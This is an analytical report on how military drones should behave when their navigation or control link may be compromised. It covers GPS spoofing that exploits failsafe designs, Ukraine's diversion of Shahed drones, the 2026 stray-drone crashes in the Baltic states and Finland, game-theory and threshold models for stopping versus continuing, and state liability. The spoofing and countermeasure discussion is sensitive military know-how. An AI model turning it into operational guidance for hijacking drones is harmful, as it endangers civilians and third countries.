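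In field experiments and simulations, researchers moved four popular drone models, two from DJI and one each from Parrot and 3DR, in directions the researchers chose. The error was under 3 degrees for the most accurately steered model and under 20 degrees for the least.

The failsafes helped the attackers because the makers had designed them to handle lost satellite signals, not false ones. Drones often lose these signals between tall buildings, so some models wait for the signal to return and then trust it again. The 3DR model did not leave its failsafe automatically, which is safer. However, it tolerated brief disagreements between its sensors so that ordinary glitches would not interrupt a flight, and an attacker could exploit that tolerance.

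Noh and colleagues expected terrorists to accept this weakness, since a drone that reacts to every alarm will often fail to finish its mission. Armies have the same incentive, and the stronger a unit's reasons to get the drone through, the less sensitive it will want the alarm to be.

The researchers thought extra antennas impractical for legitimate drones, because most consumer models measure less than a metre between motors. They recommended a traffic management system that tracks each drone against its registered route and takes control if it strays. An army cannot do this over enemy territory, but its radar crews can watch the routes home on their own side of the front. Designers can also require a drone to check a returning satellite signal against its cameras or motion sensors before relying on it.

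### How Ukraine diverted Shahed drones

The largest body of evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. In 2024 the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia now builds itself as the Geran, typically flew by satellite navigation to coordinates loaded before launch. This is the simplest form of carrying on, since the drone has no command link to jam.

A false position can still send a drone off course. Ukraine's air force used to publish how many drones it had shot down and how many were "lost", meaning that nobody shot them down and they did not reach their targets. Vakulina's *Lost and spoofed* (2024) gives these counts for October and December 2024. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, gives them for November, and Espreso's *Despite Russia’s upgrades to Shahed drones, Ukraine’s defenses remain nearly 100% effective* (2025) gives them for February. The Institute for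 Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) gives totals for spring 2025, drawn from official statements and other public sources.

| Date | Launched | Shot down | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | 105 | 78 | 23 | 22% |
| 26 November 2024 | 188 | 76 | 95 | 51% |
| 1–2 December 2024 | 110 | 52 | 50 | 45% |
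| 20 February 2025 | 161 | 80 | 78 | 48% |
| 1 March to 12 May 2025 | 7,974 | 4,188 | 2,785 | 35% |

Drones counted as lost may include decoys that crashed by themselves rather than being diverted, because Russia launches many cheap decoys alongside the armed drones. But Espreso cites videos of intact Shaheds on frozen reservoirs as evidence that some of the lost drones were real weapons.

Counts from Belarus provide a partial check. Belaruski Hajun, an independent group that monitors military activity there, recorded 9 Russian drones entering Belarus in July 2024, 12 in August, 27 in September, 49 in October and 151 in November. Of the November drones, 82 flew back into Ukrainian or Russian airspace and 66 disappeared (Oliynyk, 2024, *151 Russian UAVs flew into Belarus in November*). Some of the diverted drones may therefore still have threatened Ukraine, and drones have strayed into NATO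 countries.

Spoofing is a bargain for the defender. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* counts it among the relatively cheap ways to stop a Shahed, and most published estimates of the drone's price run from $20,000 to $80,000. But none of these figures shows that Ukraine made a Shahed strike a target Ukraine chose, which is much harder than sending the drone off course.

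Outsiders can no longer work out what share of drones Ukraine diverts, because later official figures do not separate diverted drones from those shot down. On 25 February 2026 the air force said it had "shot down/suppressed" 95 of 115 drones, according to ArmyInform's *Air Force neutralized 95 UAVs during the night enemy attack* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 4,455 propeller-driven Shaheds and decoys and 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds, but does not list how they were stopped.

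### What Russia changed

Russia responded to the weakness by fitting Shaheds with antennas that combine several receiving elements, which lets the drones ignore signals they identify as false. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, describes a move from eight elements to sixteen. Militarnyi's *Does Russia have another manufacturer of “Kometa”?* (2025) reports antennas with twelve and sixteen elements on drones recovered in March 2025.

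The share of launched drones that hit something rose at about the same time, from 3.4% in January 2025 and 2.6% in February to 17.3% in December (Anokhin, 2026, *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*). Anokhin attributes the rise to the new antennas, to cameras and modems that let crews correct a drone's course, and to targets closer to the front. Russia also launched nearly twice as many drones in December as in January, which wears down air defences. The figures do not show how much of the rise came from better navigation.

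Each new link Russia added to its drones gave Ukraine something else to attack. Early in 2026, reports described Russian strike drones using Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The Snake Island Institute says SpaceX began restricting this use by 1 February at Ukraine's request. Russia then looked for alternatives, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Russia's mesh networks are also vulnerable. Timofiy Yurkov, an electronic warfare specialist, told UNITED24 Media that breaking the mesh isolates each drone and makes mass attacks far less effective. Once an operator can control a drone in flight, the drone again needs a rule for what to do if it loses contact.

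Ukraine relies more on shooting drones down than it did in 2024. The Kyiv Independent reported that interceptor drones accounted for 70% of the Shaheds destroyed in January 2026. This may be because diversion had become harder, or simply because interceptors had become plentiful after Ukraine built 100,000 of them in 2025. Spoofing was still tricking some Shaheds into landing in December 2025, according to Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025).

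Russia has also turned to faster drones. Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, counted 6,421 Russian drones launched in November 2026, about 44% of them jet-powered, and 5,284 brought down. Speed makes a drone harder to shoot down, but Yurkov points out that it doesn't protect against radio interference.

Designs from 2025 and 2026 have made navigation harder to falsify, but still not safe. Better antennas, signed Galileo signals and cameras that match the ground to stored pictures each block some false positions, and a drone that uses all three is much harder to divert than a 2024 Shahed. There is far less public evidence about failsafes. The Ukrainian figures cover drones diverted in mid-flight, not how newer drones behave when they receive a false signal while recovering from a failure.

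### A game between owner and enemy

If the enemy can learn any fixed default, the owner might do better by varying it. A small invented game shows how much this could help. The owner chooses whether the drones stop or continue when their link is suspect, and the enemy, without seeing that choice, chooses whether to jam them or try to hijack them. The owner doesn't see the enemy's choice either. The game is zero-sum, so the enemy gains whatever the owner loses. The numbers are the owner's losses in arbitrary units.

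| | Enemy jams | Enemy tries a hijack |
|---|---|---|
| Drones stop | 6 | 2 |
| Drones continue | 1 | 10 |

Stopping under jamming carries a loss of 6, because the mission fails and the enemy may capture drones. Stopping during a hijack carries a loss of only 2, because a hijacker can do little with a stopped drone. Continuing under jamming carries a loss of 1, but continuing during a hijack can put a live weapon in the enemy's hands.

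If the drones always stop, the enemy will jam them, and the owner loses 6. If they always continue, the enemy will try a hijack, and the owner loses 10. Now suppose that they stop with probability p:

- Expected loss if the enemy jams: 6p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5p
- Expected loss if the enemy tries a hijack: 2p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 8p

Stopping more often raises the owner's expected loss from jamming and lowers it from hijacking. The worst case is smallest when the two losses are equal, which happens when 13p = 9, or p = 9/13. The drones then stop on about 69% of missions, and the owner's expected loss is 58/13, or about 4.5, whatever the enemy does. That is about a quarter less than the loss of 6 from always stopping.

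The enemy gains nothing from knowing the figure 9/13, but it must not learn what the drones will do on a particular mission. If it does, it will jam the drones that are going to stop and hijack the ones that are going to continue. The owner's expected loss then rises to 94/13, or about 7.2, which is more than if the drones always stopped. With these numbers, always stopping is better if the enemy finds out in advance on more than five missions in nine. That could easily happen at the front, where an enemy can jam a swarm, watch it for ten seconds and then decide whether to try to hijack it.

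The result also depends on what the enemy can do. Shepard and colleagues judged a sophisticated spoofer to be orders of magnitude harder to build than a jammer. Against an enemy who can only jam, always continuing loses 1, and the random mixture wastes about 3.5. If a hijack would mean a loss of 30 because the targets are near a town, the best mixture stops on 88% of missions and still loses about 5.4, so randomizing helps little when a hijack would do the most harm.

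Reducing the damage from a hijack works better than hiding whether the drones will continue or stop. Suppose that time limits, a fixed target list and a fuze that expires cut the owner's loss from a hijack from 10 to 4. If the drones always continue within those limits, the owner loses at most 4, even if the enemy knows the rule. That is less than the loss under the best mix of continuing and stopping without the limits. Mixing in some stopping as well would lower the loss to about 3.1.

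### Why allies and lawyers want predictable drones

The game includes only the owner's losses and the enemy's gains, so it leaves out the people who raise most of the objections to unpredictable drones.

Infantry waiting for a strike need to know whether it is coming. If five drones are on their way to attack guns and each stops with probability 9/13, then on average about 1.5 continue, and there is a 16% chance that none do. If the group makes a single draw for all five, the chance that none continue is 69%. A company commander planning an advance would probably prefer drones that always turn back when jammed, because then the artillery can plan to take over.

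Random routes could make it harder for air defence crews, who may have only seconds, to decide whether an approaching armed drone is one of their own. Such routes would also defeat the purpose of the written lost-link procedures that civil regulators require.

Every outcome that the draw allows has to be lawful by itself. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and a commander who left it to chance whether a drone attacked beside a road would struggle to show that the attack was a considered decision. Testers also have more work, because ten independent yes-or-no choices give 1,024 combinations. After an accident, investigators have to establish which behaviour the drone was meant to follow and whether its software followed it correctly.

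Supporters of randomness can reply that a drone need not surprise its own side, because the planner can make the random choice before launch and tell everyone who needs to know. This addresses the concerns of the infantry and air defence crews but not those of the testers, and each additional person who knows the result makes a leak more likely.

### Secret defaults for a single mission

A compromise is to publish or approve a short menu of behaviours and keep secret which one a given mission will use. Cryptographers similarly assume that the enemy knows how a cipher works and protect only the key, which they can change. A mission-specific default is no longer useful to the enemy once the mission ends, whereas a permanent default that leaks has to be replaced across the whole fleet.

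The lawyers and testers then check every item on the menu in advance. The planner uses a random draw to pick one for each mission, because people who try to choose at random tend to fall into habits. The planner records the result for investigators and gives it to the air defence crews on the route home. Each drone should carry only its own instructions, so that a captured one does not reveal what the other nineteen will do.

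Some rules should never vary, especially refusing new strike orders over a suspect link and locking a weapon when its approval expires. The enemy gains little from knowing these rules, and making them unpredictable would risk other people's safety. The planner can vary the recovery site, the height of the route home, how long a drone holds before it returns, and whether an unarmed drone finishes its route. A fixed recovery site is probably the most useful of these for an enemy to know, because interceptor crews could wait there.

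In the twenty-drone case, the planner could randomly assign five drones to each of four recovery sites. Air defence crews would know all four sites and the hours in which to expect arrivals, but an enemy who saw one drone turn back would learn little about the others. The last drone would also land 28 minutes after turning back, instead of 43.

The planner can also hide how long the approvals for the five field guns last by setting each at random between four and five minutes. The drones arrive after three minutes, so a shorter approval only reduces their time to search. An enemy trying to delay them until their weapons lock would not know how long the delay had to last, and no approval would outlast the five minutes for which the ground around the guns can be presumed clear. The approval for the roadside gun stays at 32 seconds.

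## What a wrong choice costs people outside the fight

Commanders set time limits and lock weapons partly to protect people who have no part in the war. The best public evidence of what these people stand to lose comes from 2026, when dozens of military drones strayed into Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland, four NATO members that border Russia. Most of the drones seem to have been Ukrainian, on their way to Russia's Baltic ports. Those ports handle nearly 40% of Russia's oil and gas exports, according to Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). As far as is known, the drones flew planned routes and did not coordinate as a swarm, but their owners still had to decide what a drone should do when an enemy interferes with its navigation.

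### Four countries in one week

On 23 March a Ukrainian drone that radar had not detected crashed near Lake Lavysas in southern Lithuania. Two days later one came down in eastern Latvia and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia, without disrupting the power supply. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, judged that the drones were probably attacking the ports of Primorsk and Ust-Luga when Russian electronic warfare pushed them off course. The three governments put more emphasis on Russia's responsibility, as the aggressor, than on Ukraine's.

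The blame went beyond what the physical evidence showed. The Latvian National Armed Forces' *A drone that crashed in Latvia has been identified* (2026) reports that the military recognised the drone as Ukrainian from its debris. Debris can show who made a drone, but rarely why it left its route.

Two more drones crashed in south-eastern Finland on 29 March. Ukraine apologised and named Russian electronic warfare as the "most likely cause", according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Blames Russian Electronic Warfare for Drones Crashing in Finland*. Finnish authorities first identified one as an AN196, a long-range attack drone. Investigators later concluded that the drones were Chaikas, cheap decoys carrying a few kilograms of explosive, according to Militarnyi's *Finland Identifies Downed Ukrainian Drones in March as Chaika Decoy Drones* (2026). Armies have little reason to buy good navigation for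 decoys, so decoys are probably more likely to stray.

Two drones also fell in Estonia on 31 March. An Estonian official said they had most likely gone off course while Russia was diverting attackers (European Pravda's *Pieces of unidentified drone found in Estonia* (2026)).

Russian officials and media instead claimed that the Baltic states had let Ukraine use their airspace for attacks. All three denied it, and Latvia formally accused Moscow of disinformation and demanded a retraction, as EDMO's *How Russian propaganda created the tale of Baltics opening the skies* recounts.

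### The fuel depot at Rezekne

On 7 May two drones crossed from Russia into Latvia and hit a fuel depot at Rezekne, 40 km from the border. They damaged four empty oil tanks and injured nobody. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, reports that schools in the town closed and firefighters put out a smouldering area of about 30 square metres. Latvian officials first said they had not shot the drones down because they could not guarantee the safety of people below.

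The political damage was much larger. The defence minister, Andris Sprūds, resigned three days later after the prime minister said he had lost her trust, and she soon had to resign too.

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and said Russia had deliberately diverted them. *Russia deliberately redirects Ukrainian drones into Baltic airspace* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026) reports him as saying that investigations of the Latvian crashes had confirmed Russian interference. Höller called the statement the strongest public confirmation yet of deliberate diversion. But it came from the government whose drones had done the damage, and proof that Russia interfered with the drones would not prove that it meant to send them into Latvia.

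On 19 May a Romanian fighter shot down a Ukrainian drone over southern Estonia, and the next day Lithuanian members of parliament sheltered underground as a drone approached Vilnius.

### From September to the end of November

At about two in the morning on 1 September, Estonian forces detected around a dozen drones near the border during a Ukrainian attack on north-western Russia. One headed for Narva but turned back before crossing the border. Another entered south-eastern Estonia half an hour later. Neither crashed in Estonia. Myronyshena (2026), in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*, relays the air force commander's account of the two flights, which assigns no blame.

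Two weeks later, on the night of 15 September, NATO fighters over Lithuania shot down a Russian Gerbera drone that was carrying an explosive device. President Gitanas Nausėda said preliminary information indicated that the drone had been meant for Ukraine and that Ukrainian electronic warfare had thrown it off course (Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026)). Nothing suggests that Ukraine wanted an armed drone over its ally, so a diverted drone can end up in a third country without anyone aiming it there.

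The most widespread alert came on 11 November, when at least four drones entered Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports no injuries, but one warning covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people. Fighter jets tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and failed, according to *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (Euronews, 2026). One drone crossed Lithuania and Latvia before entering Estonia, and three weeks later the Estonian defence minister still had no confirmed explanation for it.

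On 27 November a drone briefly crossed into eastern Latvia, and Estonia sounded alerts in six counties. Latvia sent up an interceptor drone, which returned without identifying the intruder, so the military could not say where the intruder came from (Cole 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

A few days later, Estonia's defence minister said that Ukrainian drones had entered the country's airspace 39 times on 12 days and that six had come down there (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). Most stayed only minutes. Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against nearby targets in the same period. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than about 2% crossed the border, though the true share could be somewhat higher because Estonian radar detects objects below 100 metres only intermittently.

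### What the evidence supports

The drones strayed, and some carried explosives. Governments have confirmed that many were Ukrainian and at least one was Russian. Most other claims about them are inferences.

Ukrainian ministers say Russia deliberately steers Ukrainian drones into NATO countries. A foreign ministry spokesman told Reuters that Kyiv had intelligence to prove it, but Ukraine has not published that intelligence. Estonia's foreign minister also said Russia was "directing" the drones (Euromaidan Press, *Russia is “directing” Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, Estonian foreign minister says*, 2026). But in June Estonia's defence minister told 24 Канал "we do not know exactly", while still blaming Russian electronic warfare.

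*Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, calls claims of systematic takeover "likely exaggerated" and navigation errors caused by jamming more plausible. That fits the University of Texas experiments, in which precise steering proved hard. Russia could still benefit from diversions it didn't plan, and could choose not to prevent them.

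Ukraine's route planning is also in dispute. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately flew drones close to the Baltic border because Russia would hesitate to fire towards NATO territory. Kyiv denied this and said it chose routes that minimised the danger to its allies. Estonia's defence minister said the possible causes included Russian air defences and human or technical errors in setting routes.

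Russia's accusation has the least evidence behind it. Its ambassador told the UN Security Council in May that Ukraine planned to launch drones from Latvia, and warned that Russia would fire back. Its envoy to the OSCE, a European security organisation, later said Estonia was providing its airspace for attacks, according to a Russian state media report, *Украинские дроны почти 40 раз нарушали воздушное пространство Эстонии* (Николаев, 2026). Estonian investigators have found nothing in the recovered drone parts to contradict Ukraine's statement that it did not mean to use Estonian airspace.

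The largest gap in what is known is how the drones were set to behave by default. They kept flying after something went wrong, which is consistent with a rule to carry on, but also with software that never noticed a false position. In Rezekne, drones on a campaign against oil facilities hit oil tanks in the wrong country, and some European officials wondered whether the drones had picked targets themselves. Latvia's foreign minister answered that the two drones investigators had examined were not of a type that could do so and that further details were classified (Schifrin and Kopelev, in *NATO's Baltic flank in crossfire between Ukrainian drones and Russian targets*). If that is right, either the drones hit the tanks by a remarkable coincidence or somebody steered them there.

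### Whether anyone changed the drones

In May, Latvian officials suggested that Ukrainian operators could change a drone's flight path or trigger its self-destruction when it entered Baltic airspace (LRT, *Lithuania doesn’t allow Ukraine drones to use its airspace*, 2026). Estonia's defence minister asked Ukraine to fly "as far from NATO territory as possible" (Newswav, *Europe’s risk from Ukrainian drones*, 2026). Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was working to reduce the risk of further incidents.

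Ukraine does not appear to have announced forbidden zones or off-route self-destruction since then. Its public agreements are about air defence. Xinhua's *Ukraine, Baltic countries deepen drone cooperation amid airspace concerns* (2026) reports that on 9 June Ukraine signed a declaration with Estonia on security cooperation, including air defence, and an agreement with Latvia on countering drones. Ukraine may have changed its software without saying so, since publishing a new default would help Russia. The Estonian incursions continued until at least 27 November, but outsiders cannot tell whether the number of incursions per drone launched fell without knowing how many drones were launched each month.

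An operator needs a working link to trigger self-destruction, and an automatic trigger needs an accurate position, which a drone that has strayed over the border may not have.

A fuze timer, which protects the neutral state in the twenty-drone case, works poorly at this range. A 900 km flight at 150 km/h takes six hours. A 10 km/h headwind adds about 26 minutes, and a timer that allows for that wind lets a drone in still air fly about 64 km too far. Rezekne is 40 km inside Latvia. A drone diverted halfway would have three hours left on its timer.

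Camera navigation would help more, with a rule that a drone locks its weapon when it cannot confirm its position. A route further from the border would also help more, and it needs no new equipment. But Ukraine might lose more drones that way if the Swedish source is right that the border gives them some protection.

Countries outside the war have also paid for defence against drones. Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back* (2026) compares a $400,000 air-to-air missile with a $35,000 drone. Estonia's defence minister estimated that keeping the country's anti-drone weapons ready around the clock would take more than 1,000 people.

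At least twelve drones have come down in the Baltic states and Finland in 2026, and by early December they seem to have killed or injured nobody. Even if each crash had a one in ten chance of killing somebody, twelve crashes in a row would kill nobody 28% of the time, so this record does not prove that stray drones are nearly harmless. Elsewhere, a Russian drone hit a block of flats in the Romanian city of Galati on 29 May and injured two people, and a stray Ukrainian missile killed two people on a Polish farm in 2022.

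### When stopping is worth the lost mission

A planner must weigh that danger against the value of the mission. Let V be the loss from stopping a sound mission, C the harm from continuing a compromised one, and p the probability that the enemy has compromised the mission. Suppose for now that stopping prevents all the harm.

- Expected loss from stopping: (1 − p)V
- Expected loss from continuing: pC

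Stopping is better when pC is larger than (1 − p)V, which rearranges to

p > V / (V + C)

The reasoning that sets the threshold for a drone's smaller precautions also applies to the whole mission. If V is 1 and C is 9, as might be true of an armed drone that is near a neutral town and has no target, the drone should stop when the probability that its link is compromised exceeds 10%. If V is 4 and C is 1, as for a drone about to hit a gun that is firing on troops from empty fields, it should continue until that probability exceeds 80%.

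When the detector described earlier raises an alarm, the attack is real 84% of the time if the enemy attacks one mission in ten, and 32% of the time if it attacks one in a hundred. The drone near the town should stop in both cases. The drone attacking the gun should stop in the first case, though only by a narrow margin, and continue in the second.

The detector is worth a great deal in the first case. Where the enemy attacks one mission in ten, a drone without a detector loses 0.9 per mission on average, whether it always stops or always continues. With a detector that catches 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 2% of safe missions, the average loss from stopping at each alarm is

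0.1 × 0.05 × 9 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.063

But stopping rarely prevents all the harm. A drone that gives up its mission still has to come down somewhere, perhaps with a live warhead. In June a farmer mowing a field in south-eastern Estonia found a crashed drone with about 5 kg of explosive, according to Tricarico (2026), in *Drohnenangriffe in baltischen Staaten*. If a share s of the harm remains after stopping, the threshold becomes

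V / (V + (1 − s)C)

| | V = 1, C = 9 | V = 4, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold if stopping prevents all harm | 10% | 80% |
| At 84% | Stop | Stop |
| At 32% | Stop | Continue |
| Threshold if half the harm remains | 18% | 89% |
| At 84% | Stop | Continue |
| At 32% | Stop | Continue |

The first drone's decision to stop at 32% is robust, because stopping would have to leave about three quarters of the harm before the drone should continue. The second drone's decision at 84% changes once about a quarter of the harm remains. If stopping does more harm than continuing, for example because the drone would blow itself up over a city, stopping is not justified at any probability. The planner then needs a less harmful way to stop, such as locking the weapon and flying on to open country.

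V and C are guesses, and it is easy to set C too low. The Rezekne drones damaged some empty tanks, but the strike also helped to bring down a government that supported Ukraine. On 30 November Russian state media reported that Moscow would take Estonia's "hostile actions" into account in its military planning. A planner who counts only the likely blast damage leaves out the small chance of a wider war, which would do far more harm than everything else in the sum.

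### Who answers for the damage

The general rules on state responsibility are in articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often apply many of them as customary law. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces and must make full reparation if that conduct breaches its obligations to another state. The breach generally does not have to be intentional. Ukraine is therefore the obvious state to claim against first over Rezekne.

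Ukraine could argue force majeure, meaning that an irresistible force or unforeseen event made it materially impossible to keep the drones out. A state cannot use this excuse if it helped to create the situation or accepted the risk. Blaming Russian jamming may have been reasonable in March, but the argument was harder to make by May, because Ukraine then knew that drones on these routes could stray. The articles also leave open how far Ukraine's right of self-defence against Russia excuses harm to third states.

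Russia would share responsibility, or bear most of it, if it had deliberately steered the drones into Latvia, so the unproved claim that it did matters legally. The case against Russia is much weaker if it only jammed drones over its own territory, although Ukraine can point out that Russia began the war.

The International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. If Russia could show that Estonia had opened its airspace for such use, it would have a legal complaint against Estonia. The Baltic states arm Ukraine, and lawyers disagree about whether such states are still neutral in the traditional sense. Either way, their airspace is inviolable and they may shoot down intruders.

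If a drone destroys someone's house, the owner will usually find it hard to sue, because courts generally give foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do in war. The owner then depends on insurance or on their own government to press a claim. Finnish police opened an inquiry into "grossly negligent endangerment", according to the German broadcaster DW, and Latvia began criminal proceedings. But a foreign soldier who planned a drone's route on orders would probably claim immunity too.

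Under space law, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. No comparable treaty covers military drones, but states sometimes pay anyway. In 1944, American bombers that had lost their way killed about 40 people in the neutral Swiss town of Schaffhausen. By 1949 the United States had paid Switzerland about 62 million francs for this and other wartime bombing damage.

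NATO allies have rules for a related problem, harm done by the defenders. If debris from a Romanian missile hit an Estonian barn, NATO's 1951 agreement on visiting forces would normally have Estonia settle the owner's claim and Romania bear 75% of the cost. Ukraine is not a member of NATO, so its allies would have to negotiate a similar arrangement for its drones. A standing fund would at least let a farmer be paid without waiting for governments to agree on who jammed the drone.

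### A failed mission also costs lives

Ukrainians can fairly object that attention to stray drones overlooks the people a successful strike would have saved. Russian drones and missiles killed 27 civilians in one night in mid-May 2026, while no deaths from stray drones have been reported in the Baltic states or Finland. Suppose an uncompromised drone sent against a launch site has one chance in a hundred of preventing such an attack, which would save 0.27 lives on average. If a hijacked drone has one chance in ten of killing one outsider, the expected harm is 0.1 lives, and the drone should continue until the probability of compromise reaches 73%.

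An army that ignored this argument would write defaults that get its own people killed. The argument is weaker for an oil port than for a launch site, because the lives saved by cutting Russia's export income are further off and much harder to count. The person estimating the lives saved is also usually the one who wants the strike, and the people in Rezekne had no say.

A planner could give harm to outsiders more weight than harm to the warring sides, but in this example would have to multiply it by almost six before the drone should stop at a 32% alarm. The law goes further in one respect, because an attacker striking an enemy target may weigh incidental harm to civilians against military advantage, but no military advantage gives it a right to use a third state's territory. It seems better to reduce the harm than to argue about the multiplier. A drone that keeps flying over the Baltic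 states with its weapon locked sets the mission back no more than an armed one would, since its target was never there.

In the twenty-drone case, this leads to different decisions for different drones. Suppose the neighbours' alarms put the probability of compromise at 84% for the five drones attacking the field guns. If each drone's camera then confirms that its target is a gun, and that check is as reliable as the first and independent of it, the probability falls to 21%, well below their 80% threshold, so they strike. The six armed drones without targets have a threshold of 10%, because they have little to gain and a neutral border is 15 km away. They go home even if their own cameras find nothing wrong.
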